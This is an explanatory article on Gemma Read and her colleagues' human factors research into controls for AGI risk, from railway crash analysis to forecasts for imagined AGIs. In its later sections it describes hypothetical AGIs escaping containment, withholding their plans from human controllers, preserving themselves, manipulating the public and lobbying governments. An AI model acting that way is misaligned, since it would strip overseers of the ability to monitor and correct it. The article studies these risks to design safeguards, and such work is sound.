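# Gemma Read on human factors and systems-thinking controls for AGI risk

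## Gemma Read, her field and the project on AGI controls (to 2020)

Gemma J. M. Read is an Australian researcher in human factors and ergonomics (HFE), the discipline that studies and designs how people work with technology and organisations to improve safety, performance and wellbeing. Most of her research is on transport, particularly railway level crossings. Since 2020 she has also published with colleagues at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC), in Queensland, on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The group defines AGI as a non-human agent with human-level intelligence or above across many tasks. It applies accident-prevention methods to such agents and looks for controls, which are any measures that keep a risk within bounds, from design features to laws.

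Gemma Read's UniSC profile lists degrees in law and behavioural science from La Trobe University, then a postgraduate diploma in psychology and a doctorate from Monash University. She is now Professor of Psychology and directs the Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science. Her doctoral thesis, *Extension and application of cognitive work analysis to improve pedestrian safety* (2015), dealt with pedestrians at level crossings. Read argued that collisions emerge from interactions between people, equipment and organisations, whereas investigators had traditionally attributed them to pedestrians' errors or violations. Cognitive work analysis, a set of methods for mapping what a system allows people to do, could describe a crossing well but gave designers no guidance on how to improve one, so she built a toolkit to provide it. She tried the toolkit on public transport ticketing and then on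 level crossings.

Human factors experts rated the new crossing designs as more effective than the existing crossing, but the designs did not fully follow the theory behind the toolkit. Read concluded that the theory might not be the right design philosophy for public safety unless designers merged it with ordinary safety management. The thesis won a Monash medal. Its findings could be checked by watching real crossings, but work on AGI could not be checked this way because AGI did not yet exist.

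### An accident with more than one cause

A sociotechnical system is the people, technology, organisations and rules that together produce an outcome. Systems thinking explains safety and accidents by the interactions between all these parts. A crash that Read helped to analyse shows why it matters to look at the whole system.

On 5 June 2007 a loaded semi-trailer drove into the side of a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang, in northern Victoria. The crash killed eleven passengers and injured the truck driver and fourteen others. The Chief Investigator's official report, *Level Crossing Collision V/Line Passenger Train 8042 and a Truck Near Kerang* (2007), established that the flashing lights and bells were working and that the train and truck were in good condition. The lights had come on about 25 seconds before the train reached the crossing, and the train driver had sounded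 the horn. The truck driver refused to speak to investigators, who could not determine why the warnings had failed to stop the truck.

In *The crash at Kerang*, Salmon, Read and colleagues (2013) argued that the driver looked but failed to see, rather than ignoring the red light. They used schema theory, which holds that people perceive the world through mental templates built from experience. They suggested that the driver was relying on a template for a crossing with no train, and at first assumed that the lights were off. This account of the driver's thinking is an inference, since the driver had told investigators nothing. They also analysed the crossing as a system and identified factors well beyond the cab that had contributed to the crash.

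The death toll also depended partly on how the carriage had been designed years earlier, because the truck's trailer tore away part of its side and ripped seats from their mountings. The Chief Investigator recommended reviews of seating, windows, crashworthiness standards and road speed limits at crossings. The investigation found that the crossing departed only slightly from the Australian Standard and ruled this out as a factor. But in 2009 the driver was acquitted of eleven charges of culpable driving after evidence that the crossing was dangerous, the trucking magazine Owner Driver reported. A coroner's inquest in 2013 produced 25 recommendations, including changes to crossing warnings, according to *Victoria, June 2007*, a page from the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience.

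In *Behaviour by design*, a set of conference slides, Read, Liddell and colleagues (2022) contrast an "old view", in which unreliable people spoil safe systems, with a "new view", in which human error is a consequence of deeper problems and not a cause. (The earlier Kerang paper still called the driver's error the primary cause.) Their fieldwork, 120 hours of observation at 13 sites, gives the new view some support. Drivers entered late at level crossings that closed very often. Pedestrians got round the barriers where the emergency escape gates had no latches, but where the gates had latches, some pedestrians walked round by the road instead. Most of the 88 published studies of risk at level crossings that Read, Cox and colleagues (2021) collected were still about unsafe or non-compliant behaviour by road users.

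### Rasmussen's levels and the drift towards accidents

To look past the front line, an analyst needs an account of who else is in the system and what passes between them. The group takes its account from the Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen, whose *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) treated safety as a problem of control. In his account, every dangerous activity involves a physical process that can hurt people, and several layers of people above it try to keep it within limits. Decisions pass down through the layers and information passes back up.

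| Level | What it passes down | What it receives from below |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews and accident analyses |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data |
| Work | The hazardous process itself | |

Each layer adds detail to what it receives from the layer above. Legislators weigh safety against employment and trade. Regulators, industry associations and unions turn the law into rules for a kind of workplace, and each company fits those rules to its own equipment. The upward flow of information matters just as much, because people at the top can correct only the problems they hear about. Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Public opinion, markets, changes in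 education and skills, and new technology also put pressure on the layers from outside. Technology changes fastest, management more slowly, and law slowest. According to Rasmussen, regulators typically take six to ten years to work out adequate detailed rules.

Rasmussen predicted that accidents would develop out of ordinary work. Instructions cannot cover every situation, so people experiment and choose for themselves how to get a job done. Managers press for cheaper ways of working and staff find easier ones, and over time both pressures move normal practice towards the boundary of what is safe. Backup defences can hide this movement, because when one of them lapses, nothing visible happens and nobody fixes it. Eventually a normal variation in one person's behaviour sets off an accident. Rasmussen argued that if that person had acted differently, something else would very likely have set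 it off later.

His main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes equipment that added to the ship's load, excess passengers, overweight trucks, berth design, time pressure from managers and the ship's transfer to the Zeebrugge route. People in separate departments and firms made these decisions while trying to save time or money, and none of them could see the state of the defences as a whole.

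This means that adding a safety margin often helps less than expected, because people adapt and use up the extra room, much as the pedestrians did with the latched gates. Rasmussen thought it more promising to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people working near them and let them practise coping there.

The evidence for drift is suggestive. Rasmussen relied on court reports from Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. These were all disasters, so they cannot show how many organisations drift just as far without having one. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulated his idea on a computer and reproduced the behaviour he described. The pressures he named are therefore enough to cause drift in a model, but the result does not show how strongly they act in a given industry. Researchers are still working on this, and Read is one of six investigators on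 a project about "safety migration" in road transport, for which UniSC lists an Australian Research Council grant dated June 2026.

### Why safety researchers turned to AGI

The move to AGI began with Paul Salmon, Read's frequent co-author at UniSC. In January 2019, he published a call to act on the risks of advanced AI with Tony Carden, also of UniSC, and Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida. That November, the three made the case to their own profession in a conference paper, *Humanising non-human systems* (2019). UniSC's project page, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the group's reasons. The group calls existing AI artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), which can do one task or a few, such as playing chess or diagnosing an illness. An AGI would learn, improve itself and take on work it wasn't designed for, with more computing power than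 human thought can match. Safety researchers usually learn from accidents, but the worst accident with AGI would be human extinction. Rasmussen's time lags are another reason to start early, because a regulator who waits for AGI to arrive and then needs six to ten years to write rules will be very late.

HFE methods need something to analyse, however, and no AGI existed. *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021), which appeared online in 2020 and which Read did not co-write, used a fictional one as its test case: Prometheus, invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. In the story, which *AGI achieved internally* retells in updated form, a team called the Omegas uses Prometheus to make money. It starts with small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, where it can do about half the types of task acceptably, and it designs a narrow AI program for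 each type.

The three authors identified fifteen categories of HFE method and considered what each could contribute to the design of such a system. These methods are set procedures for studying work, such as task analysis, which breaks a job into steps. They concluded that every category could contribute, that some methods would need extending first, and that the profession should start at once. The three were specialists arguing for the relevance of their own discipline, and their test case was a fictional system. A developer could not tell from this conclusion alone where to begin.

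### The project and its three classes of control

The Australian Research Council, which funds university research, had by then agreed to pay for a larger effort. Its grant notice, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), records that the project, DP200100399, was approved on 19 December 2019, with A$506,574 in funding from December 2020 to December 2023. The project was to forecast the risks of AGI systems, identify the controls they would need and give designers, organisations, regulators and governments a framework to work from. The notice lists the university as recipient but no individual investigators, so Read's formal role in the grant is unclear, though her publications give a clearer picture of her part in the research.

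UniSC describes three classes of control that the project meant to design and test. Developer controls, such as regulation of AGI designers, are meant to ensure that the people who build an AGI build a safe one. Inbuilt controls are part of the AGI itself, such as moral principles or decision rules. Wider-system controls apply to the setting in which the AGI operates, and include codes of practice, monitoring and maintenance systems, and infrastructure. The classes differ in what each control acts on, so a law can be a developer control if it binds the designers, or a wider-system control if it binds the hospital or transport network that uses the AGI.

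UniSC also wrote that "the consensus", as of around 2020, expected AGI by 2050. In December 2020 the group was more guarded in *The ghost of Christmas yet to come* (Thompson, Salmon and colleagues, 2020), telling general readers only that AGI might arrive within a few decades "according to some experts". Read and her four co-authors presented the article as part of their research on managing AGI risk. University records differ on whether Jason Thompson or Salmon was first author, so it is unclear who led the writing.

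The article, published on the news site The Conversation, replaces Santa Claus with an AGI called SantaNet, whose goal is to deliver gifts to all the world's deserving children in one night. To learn who deserves a gift, SantaNet might watch children covertly all year. With about two billion children under 14 in the world, it could reduce the number who qualify by raising the standard of good behaviour, or even by giving children incentives to misbehave. To make enough toys it might use up the Earth's resources, a variation on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AGI that turns the planet into a paperclip factory. If tradition requires coal for the naughty, it might mine coal on a huge scale. The damage in the story comes from a system that pursues a narrow goal efficiently and gives no weight to anything else, without anyone wishing harm.

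The article lists three classes of control at the end but does not match them to particular harms, so the examples here are illustrations. A developer control could require SantaNet's designers to show, before launch, that the system cannot meet its target by cutting the number of eligible children. An inbuilt control could be a decision rule that forbids SantaNet to change the standard of good behaviour to save work. In the wider system, privacy law could prohibit the surveillance, and engineering controls in air traffic systems could keep SantaNet's drones out of closed airspace.

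In the airspace example, the authors ask how SantaNet would respond to such a refusal, and they warn that confrontations with a superintelligent system "will have only one outcome". If they are right, a barrier in the wider system holds only while SantaNet lacks the means to break it or has some inbuilt reason to respect it, so much of the protection has to come from the inbuilt controls. The authors imagined the harms in the article and did not estimate how likely any of this is. The group's next step was a systematic review of what other researchers had published on the risks of AGI.

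## The systematic review of AGI risks (2020 to 2023)

Scott McLean of UniSC led the review, with Read as second author and Jason Thompson, Chris Baber, Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon as co-authors. The grant for the AGI project funded it. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) asked only what risks are associated with AGI, assuming that somebody would eventually build it. The paper came out online in August 2021 and in a journal issue in July 2023, so some later authors cite it as a 2023 paper.

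### From 136 records to 16 papers

Researchers conducting a systematic review state their search terms and selection rules so that others can check and repeat the search. McLean and colleagues completed their search on 26 August 2020, using three academic databases: Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery's collection. They looked for articles that paired a term such as "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI" or "technological singularity" with one such as "risk", "threat" or "safety".

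The team included articles on the risks of AI at or above human level that were published in English in peer-reviewed journals. They excluded articles that covered only narrow AI, only the engineering of AGI or only its likely arrival date. They also excluded books, conference papers, editorials, earlier reviews, reports and papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review.

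The databases returned 136 records: 61 from Scopus, 58 from Web of Science and 17 from the Association for Computing Machinery. Removing 39 duplicates left 97. The team rejected 80 of these on title and abstract and another six after reading the full text, which left 11. They then read 18 more candidates from the bibliographies of the eligible papers and accepted five, for a total of 16. Nearly a third of the final set came from these bibliographies, which suggests that the search terms or the databases missed a good deal of the literature, even in journals.

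Half of the 16 papers are philosophical discussions, which argue from existing theories and concepts. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) discussed how to confine an AGI, as did Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). Brundage (2014) and Boyles (2018) wrote about machine ethics, and Goertzel and Pitt (2014) proposed nine ways to make an AGI friendlier to people. Pueyo (2018) considered superintelligence in an economy shaped by neoliberal policies. Sotala and Gloor (2017) wrote about suffering on a scale worse than extinction, and Torres (2019) warned about a race to build AGI.

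Five papers used models. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, mapped the events that could lead to disaster. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) modelled disagreements between experts, such as whether people could contain an AGI or make its goals safe. Naudé and Dimitri (2020) treated the race to AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor spends resources but only the winner gets the prize, and suggested a second prize as one remedy. Narain and colleagues (2019) applied models of how technologies spread and how predators and prey interact. Miller (2019) worked out how evidence about unfriendly AGI should affect hopes for humanity's long-term survival.

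Two more papers assessed existing rules. Bradley (2020) examined ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, and found that it would leave an organisation exposed to unanticipated risks from a superintelligent AI. Nindler (2019) examined the legal powers of the United Nations and proposed a treaty on AI research and an international enforcement agency. The last of the 16 papers was a survey in which Chen and Lee (2019) asked university students in Taiwan how they thought advanced AI would affect a range of occupations, autonomous vehicles and smart homes.

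McLean and colleagues recorded each paper's topic, method, risks and proposed controls, but they do not describe rating the strength of its evidence. Their results therefore show which risks researchers had written about by 2020, but not how likely those risks are.

### Six categories of risk

The team grouped the risks under six headings. They did not assign each paper to a heading, so the examples in this table are matched to headings by the papers' subjects.

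| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AGI removing itself from human control | Failures of containment during development and loss of control afterwards | Yampolskiy on confinement |
| AGIs given or developing unsafe goals | Human attempts to make goals safe, and what happens to the goals as the AGI improves itself | Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy on goal safety |
| Development of unsafe AGI | A race to be first that produces poor-quality, unsafe systems | Naudé and Dimitri on the race |
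| AGIs with poor ethics, morals and values | An AGI with no human morals, the wrong morals or no capacity for moral reasoning | Boyles on machine ethics |
| Inadequate management of AGI | Risk management and legal processes that cannot cope with AGI | Bradley on ISO 31000 |
| Existential risks | Dangers to humanity as a whole, including mass suffering | Sotala and Gloor on suffering |

A good taxonomy gives each item one place and leaves nothing out. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found in *The AI Risk Repository* that classifications of AI risk generally fail this test, and the six categories fail it too. McLean and colleagues give the example of an AGI that is told to eradicate cancer and decides that the efficient method is to eradicate people genetically predisposed to it. This AGI has an unsafe goal and poor ethics. If nobody can stop it, it has also escaped control, and if a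 regulator approved it, the management was inadequate. The categories overlap because they describe different kinds of thing: features of the AGI, the behaviour of its developers, weaknesses in institutions and, under "existential risks", an outcome that any of the others could produce.

The six definitions also leave out the effects on jobs that Chen and Lee asked about and the environmental harm that concerned Pueyo. No category covers deliberate misuse either, although the authors raise it in their introduction.

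Overlap is less of a problem for a group that expects accidents to have causes at several levels, as the Kerang crash did. An analyst could use the six headings as a checklist for finding risks, but using them to count risks would mean counting the same disaster several times. The review claims only that the risks "can be broadly categorised" in this way.

### Societal, external and internal controls

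McLean and colleagues took their scheme for controls from Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). Societal measures are things a society does about AGI, such as regulating or abandoning research. External constraints restrict an AGI from outside, for example by confining it to an environment from which it cannot communicate without permission. Internal constraints are much the same as UniSC's inbuilt controls, and most societal measures would count as developer or wider-system controls.

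The boundary between external and internal controls is blurred. An "Oracle AI" is an AGI that only answers questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy list it as an internal constraint because it depends on how people design the system. McLean and colleagues place Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's paper on Oracle AI under confinement, which they treat as external. This matters when one control is meant to back up another, because two controls from different classes may depend on the same piece of design.

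Each class also has weaknesses. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a consensus that external constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but would be useless against superintelligent ones. They still thought confinement worth having as a first line of defence, but warned that it could give developers a false sense of security. Most of the modelling papers dealt with only one class. McLean and colleagues identified Barrett and Baum's as the only study to include all three, and concluded that it may be necessary to combine them.

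Barrett and Baum modelled artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could produce it. Engineers use fault trees to study nuclear power plants, among other things. In this one, catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together:

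- It is possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself.
- Somebody builds a "seed AI" that can begin the process.
- Containment fails, so the ASI gains enough power to dominate the world.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

Stopping any one of the six prevents this kind of catastrophe. The diagram shows where each control would act. Review boards, a societal measure, could stop a dangerous project before anyone builds the seed AI, or require containment. Confinement, an external constraint, makes escape harder. Research on safe goals supports the internal constraints.

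Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the tree because the values were too uncertain. They were also unsure how some of the safety measures combine. Developers might build safety into the seed AI or correct the system's goals while it improves itself. Barrett and Baum marked this junction "AND/OR?" because either measure might be enough, with the other as a backup, or safety might require both, in which case a failure in either would leave the AI with unsafe goals.

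The systems thinkers understandably picked out this model, but it only partly supports their case for combining controls. Barrett and Baum took their list of interventions largely from Sotala and Yampolskiy, so the model's fit with Sotala and Yampolskiy's scheme is unsurprising. A fault tree also leaves out the continual feedback between levels that Rasmussen thought essential to safety.

### The missing description of the AGI

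The review's most serious criticism was that 13 of the 16 papers discussed AGI in general without describing its functions. Most formal methods of risk assessment need at least a description of the tasks and goals, and the newer ones also need a description of the surrounding system. For example, an analyst who knew only that the group's own SantaNet was superintelligent could not have predicted its surveillance of children, which follows from the task of deciding who deserves a gift, or its conflict over closed airspace, which follows from the task of making deliveries.

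Even three is a generous count. McLean and colleagues credited Bradley with specifying a "malicious" AGI, which describes a motive, and Narain and colleagues with naming manufacturing, communication and technology, which are whole sectors. Chen and Lee were more specific, listing jobs such as surgeon, translator and truck driver, but they measured students' opinions of AI, not its risks.

Defence and healthcare did not appear. McLean and colleagues found this worrying because a 2017 survey by Baum had identified 45 active AGI projects, nine of them with military connections. They suggested that the military research might be secret or might not deal with risk. Another possible reason is that they excluded reports, where some defence research might appear. The group later tried to fill the defence gap with *When tomorrow comes*, in which Salmon, Baber and colleagues assessed an imagined AGI-based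 combat drone system.

The writers who discussed only AGI in general had a reason. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that almost any goal gives an AGI a reason to acquire resources and protect itself. If that is right, some of the worst risks do not depend on whether the AGI runs a hospital or a factory. But people designing controls for a hospital, for example, also need to know which of its procedures would fail first and who could notice, and the argument does not cover that.

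### The excluded literature and the AI Risk Repository

McLean and colleagues also concluded that there was a "dearth" of peer-reviewed research on AGI risk. This finding partly reflects where they looked. They acknowledged that the formats they had excluded might contain relevant work, and that computer scientists routinely publish new research in conference proceedings. They also pointed out that fewer than a third of the 314 references in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey were peer-reviewed journal articles. The review is good evidence that journals had published little on AGI risk by August 2020, but much weaker evidence of how far researchers had studied the subject.

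The authors cared about journals because bodies such as the World Health Organization base their advice on peer-reviewed literature, so policymakers might underestimate a risk that experts discuss mainly in books and online. This is a reasonable argument for publishing more in journals, but a weaker one for excluding other work from a review of what the risks are, because a risk described in a conference paper may be just as real.

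The review is part of the AI Risk Repository, a public database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that collects published classifications of AI risk. Slattery and colleagues wrote that most earlier reviews had not searched the literature systematically, and named it as one of only two exceptions. They also used it as one of four key papers to check whether their screening software was finding relevant work. A page from the MIT AI Risk Repository, *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), presents the review's six categories as the eighth framework in the collection. In the version with 65 classifications, the average one covered eight of the repository's 24 types of risk, and the broadest covered 19.

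Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI risk repository* that by March 2026 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. It began with 43 frameworks in August 2024. The increase is only a rough measure of growth in the literature, because the repository covers all AI and its editors sometimes add older work. But all nine frameworks that the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists as new additions date from 2023 or later. They include preprints, conference papers and government reports, which McLean and colleagues would have excluded.

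Some of the newer work also draws on better evidence. Li and colleagues (2025) based their classification on 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie (2024) used 135 involving chatbots. These incidents involve existing systems, but researchers can use them to compare their categories with real events. Research on losing control of a far more capable AI has changed less. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) found that discussions of a sudden loss of control still tend to neglect concrete scenarios and risk models, and built a risk model from a fictional scenario.

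## Forecasting the risks of imagined AGI systems (2022 to 2024)

In its review, the group had criticized most writers for not specifying the AGI they were worried about, so it had to specify one in its next studies. Between 2022 and 2024 it published four papers on two imagined systems, an AGI that runs a state's roads and an AGI that flies combat aircraft, and used methods developed for existing workplaces to look for risks in both. The same eight researchers wrote all four papers. Salmon was first author of two, and McLean and Read were first authors of one each.

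### An AGI that runs the roads

An envisioned world is a detailed description of a system that does not yet exist, written so that analysts can look for the system's risks. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) describes an imagined government-owned AGI called MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network), which manages road transport in one Australian state around 2050. The paper belongs to a 2023 issue of the journal *Ergonomics* but went online on 2 January 2024.

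MILTON's stated goal is a safe, efficient, and environmentally and economically sustainable road system. It controls self-driving vehicles, electronic signs, surveillance systems and other roadside infrastructure, but many people still drive their own cars. It communicates with the public through apps, radio, news media and social media. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

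The researchers developed this description in three online workshops, starting from the jobs people now do in road transport and asking which ones an AGI could take over. They also drew on a STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) model of Australia's existing road system from an earlier study led by Read. STAMP treats accidents as failures of control and feedback between levels of a system.

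They then mapped MILTON with Work Domain Analysis (WDA), the first phase of cognitive work analysis, which Read had used in her thesis. WDA maps a system from its purposes and values down to its physical objects. *Sports Organizations as Complex Systems*, a study of an elite netball organisation, sets out the method's five levels. The MILTON entries in this table are illustrations.

| Level | What it contains | Possible entry for MILTON |
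|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for, and the outside constraints on it | Manage the state's road transport |
| Values and priority measures | Criteria for judging progress | Fewer deaths and injuries |
| Purpose-related functions | General functions the system needs | Monitor the roads |
| Object-related processes | What the physical objects can and cannot do | Detect a stopped vehicle |
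| Physical objects | Equipment and other resources | Roadside cameras |

Links join each entry to the levels above and below it. The upward links show why an entry is there. For example, the cameras detect stopped vehicles, which helps MILTON monitor the roads and so prevent injuries. The downward links show how the system achieves each purpose, usually by several means, so an analyst can see what might replace the cameras if they fail.

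### Three networks and their density

The team used Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) to show who has to pass what information to whom, which a WDA map does not show. EAST describes a system as linked networks of tasks, agents and information. Six of the eight authors, including Read, drew the networks in a two-day workshop, and Neville Stanton and Chris Baber then reviewed them.

The task network has five broad tasks: operating the road system, monitoring the road system, operating the AGI, managing the AGI and managing public relations. Together they cover 37 sub-tasks. People monitor only the management of the AGI. The team linked two tasks if MILTON or the people around it would do them together or in sequence, or if one influenced or depended on the other. The social network has 33 agents. These are people, organisations or technologies, such as cyclists, insurers, the police,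 cameras and social media. The information network has 41 items, including traffic status, crash data, complaints and MILTON's own plans.

Network density is the number of links in a network divided by the number possible. The links have a direction, so each of *n* tasks can link to every other task, which makes *n* × (*n* − 1) possible links. Five tasks allow 5 × 4 = 20. The team drew 15, so the density was 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

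McLean and colleagues took this to mean that the tasks depend heavily on one another, so that poor monitoring, for example, would soon lead to poor operation of the roads. That is plausible, but the figure partly reflects how the team divided the work. They defined the tasks broadly to keep the networks manageable, and tasks as broad as "road system operations" are bound to affect one another.

Next, four of the analysts, again including Read, worked out which of the 41 items of information would have to pass along each link between tasks and between agents. This produced a long table in which each entry has a sender, a receiver and an item of information.

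### Breaking one link

In EAST Broken Links (EAST-BL), analysts remove each transfer of information in turn and identify what could go wrong. McLean did this for the whole table, Paul Salmon checked the results and the other authors reviewed them. Brandon King then coded each risk by the goals it threatened, adding new categories for risks that fell outside MILTON's stated goals.

One entry concerns MILTON's plans. MILTON and its human controllers are both agents in the social network, and the team judged that "AGI plans" should pass along the link from MILTON to the controllers. McLean considered what would happen if the plans never arrived. The controllers could not compare what MILTON planned to do with what they had programmed it to do, and they would lose the ability to keep an appropriate level of control. The team classed this as a risk of MILTON removing itself from human control.

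McLean and colleagues suggest, for example, that MILTON, in pursuing its goals, might make the roads less usable for people who drive their own cars. Its controllers could refuse such a plan if they saw it in advance, but otherwise they might hear of the change only from drivers' complaints.

The entry applies whatever the reason the plans failed to arrive, and McLean and colleagues allow that MILTON might withhold information intentionally or unintentionally. The difference matters for designing controls, because a backup channel would help with a technical fault, but an AGI deliberately hiding its plans could keep them off both channels. McLean and colleagues say controllers need access to MILTON's "mind", including its data, simulations and plans, so that they know what it is aware of. They call this access a critical design requirement and a new direction for research, but do not explain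 how to provide it.

The same link also carries MILTON's explanations, behaviour, awareness and simulated scenarios, and losing any of these produces a similar risk. A break between the tasks of managing and operating the AGI could mean that MILTON never receives its objectives and chooses its own.

### What the 363 risks contain

The analysis produced 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents.

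| Category | From task links | From agent links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaving human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The totals add up to 488, not 363, because one risk can fall in several categories. For example, if MILTON lacks information on the status of connected vehicles, it cannot manage them safely or efficiently, so the team counted that risk under both headings.

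McLean and colleagues wrote that more than 80 per cent of the risks related to safety and efficiency. The published totals cannot confirm this because they don't show how many risks fell into both categories. Together, the two categories could cover anywhere from 183 risks (just over half), if every efficiency risk was also a safety risk, to 315 (87 per cent), if none was.

Many of these risks are mundane. If crash data does not reach vehicle manufacturers or MILTON, the manufacturers cannot use it to design safer cars and MILTON cannot learn about new kinds of crash. The authors considered this damage to learning a core finding, though they conceded it may seem obvious that missing data would make MILTON perform worse. They added that a version of the problem exists today, because police often record crashes for legal purposes rather than to help prevent future ones.

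The public relations risks were more surprising because, according to the paper, earlier research on AGI risk had not identified them. If MILTON does not tell the public how it is performing against its goals, people may distrust it and even have it removed. Removal would be a failure for the project but not necessarily for the public, since the power to remove a badly performing AGI is itself a control. Because the list of risks is organised around MILTON's goals, it does not separate harm to road users from harm to MILTON's prospects.

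The team counted how often each category came up but did not estimate how likely or severe the risks were, so the totals do not measure danger either. The totals also depend on how finely the analysts divided the system. If they had treated the 37 sub-tasks as separate tasks, the same imagined system would have had up to 1,332 possible links to break instead of 20, and presumably many more risks.

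Some of the paper's most alarming possibilities came from the authors' wider discussion rather than from the broken links. They noticed that personal apps, social media and news media were well placed to pass information through the network, and reasoned that MILTON might use them to manipulate road users, perhaps with a campaign against human drivers. They thought it might also lobby governments or press insurers to raise premiums, and might eventually recommend abolishing the road transport system because it kills and injures too many people. These worries are reasonable, but they involve MILTON using its links effectively, so breaking the links would not reveal them.

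### The uncrewed combat aircraft

The group published its work on an AGI-based uncrewed combat aerial vehicle, an armed aircraft with no pilot on board, first. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) analysed the vehicle using Work Domain Analysis-Broken Nodes (WDA-BN). A node is an entry in a WDA map, such as a purpose, value, function or object. The analyst supposes that one node fails and follows the links to see what else in the system is affected.

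The method can therefore detect failures even when no message is missing. Suppose the map of a combat aircraft includes protecting civilians as a value. If the AGI disregards that value, it may harm civilians while destroying its targets, even though its sensors, weapons and communications all work perfectly. The paper's main finding was of this type. Salmon and colleagues concluded that the most critical risks came from an AGI that pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or that became "super-intelligent" and beyond human management, rather than from poor performance.

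Read led the next paper, *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023), a short one for a British conference in April 2023. She and her colleagues applied three methods to an imagined aircraft of the same kind, an approach they called "many model". Their abstract does not name the methods, but two were probably WDA-BN and EAST-BL, which they used in the longer journal article that followed. That article's abstract does not identify a third. In the conference paper, they described the most critical risks in almost the same words as in the 2022 paper. The same eight people wrote both papers about the same type of imagined aircraft, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

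The journal article was *When tomorrow comes*, which Salmon and colleagues published on 5 February 2024. They sorted the risks into five categories. The abstract lists these without definitions, so the explanations here follow the two earlier papers for goal alignment and super-intelligence, and ordinary usage for the rest:

- Sub-optimal performance risks: the AGI does its job badly, for example by misidentifying a target.
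- Goal alignment risks: the AGI pursues a goal at the expense of other things the system should protect.
- Super-intelligence risks: the AGI becomes so capable that people can no longer manage it.
- Over-control risks: there is too much control, which could mean an AGI that takes over people's decisions or people who restrict the AGI so tightly that it cannot work.
- Enfeeblement risks: people come to depend on the AGI and lose the skills to manage without it.

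Salmon and colleagues judged that existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks, but that the remaining risk categories would need new controls on developers, within the AGI and in the wider system. They described goal alignment and super-intelligence risks as new to conventional safety management.

Super-intelligence would be a new problem because conventional safety management relies on people who understand a machine well enough to inspect it, correct it or switch it off, and a super-intelligent AGI might leave nobody able to do so. The case that goal alignment is a new problem is weaker. At Zeebrugge, Rasmussen found an organisation pursuing one goal at the expense of another, as people saved time and money while the ferry's defences weakened. An AGI would differ by making the trade-off itself, perhaps faster than managers could notice.

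The aircraft studies also give reason not to judge the importance of MILTON's risk categories by the number of risks in each. Only 21 of MILTON's 363 risks, about 6 per cent, concern the AGI leaving human control, while the great majority concern a road system that works less well than it should. In the aircraft papers, the authors considered loss of human control among the most critical risks and poor performance less critical.

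### Testing the forecasts

Nobody outside the research team validated the MILTON networks or the risks drawn from them. McLean and colleagues acknowledged this but pointed out that members of the team had developed EAST and EAST-BL, and that the team had long experience of road safety research. They also argued that there were no experts to ask because, as far as they knew, nobody was building an AGI to manage roads.

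This is true of the system as a whole but not of its parts. Traffic controllers, police officers and insurers could have said whether the links to them looked realistic, and AI researchers could have commented on what MILTON would likely report about itself. A second team could also have analysed the same envisioned world to see whether it found the same risks. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had disagreed. The weakness extends beyond this group. Baber and Young (2021) wrote in *Making ergonomics accountable*, a paper on the reliability, validity and usefulness of their field's methods, that the ergonomics community still had much to do. Baber is also an author of the MILTON study.

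The social network is also inconsistent with its description. McLean and colleagues state that they included only interactions between MILTON and other agents, and they list the omission of other interactions as a limitation. With 33 agents, that rule allows at most 64 links, one in each direction between MILTON and each of the other 32, but the paper reports 546. The figures for individual agents do not fit the rule either. Personal apps have outgoing links to 84 per cent of the other agents, whereas a link to MILTON alone would be 3 per cent.

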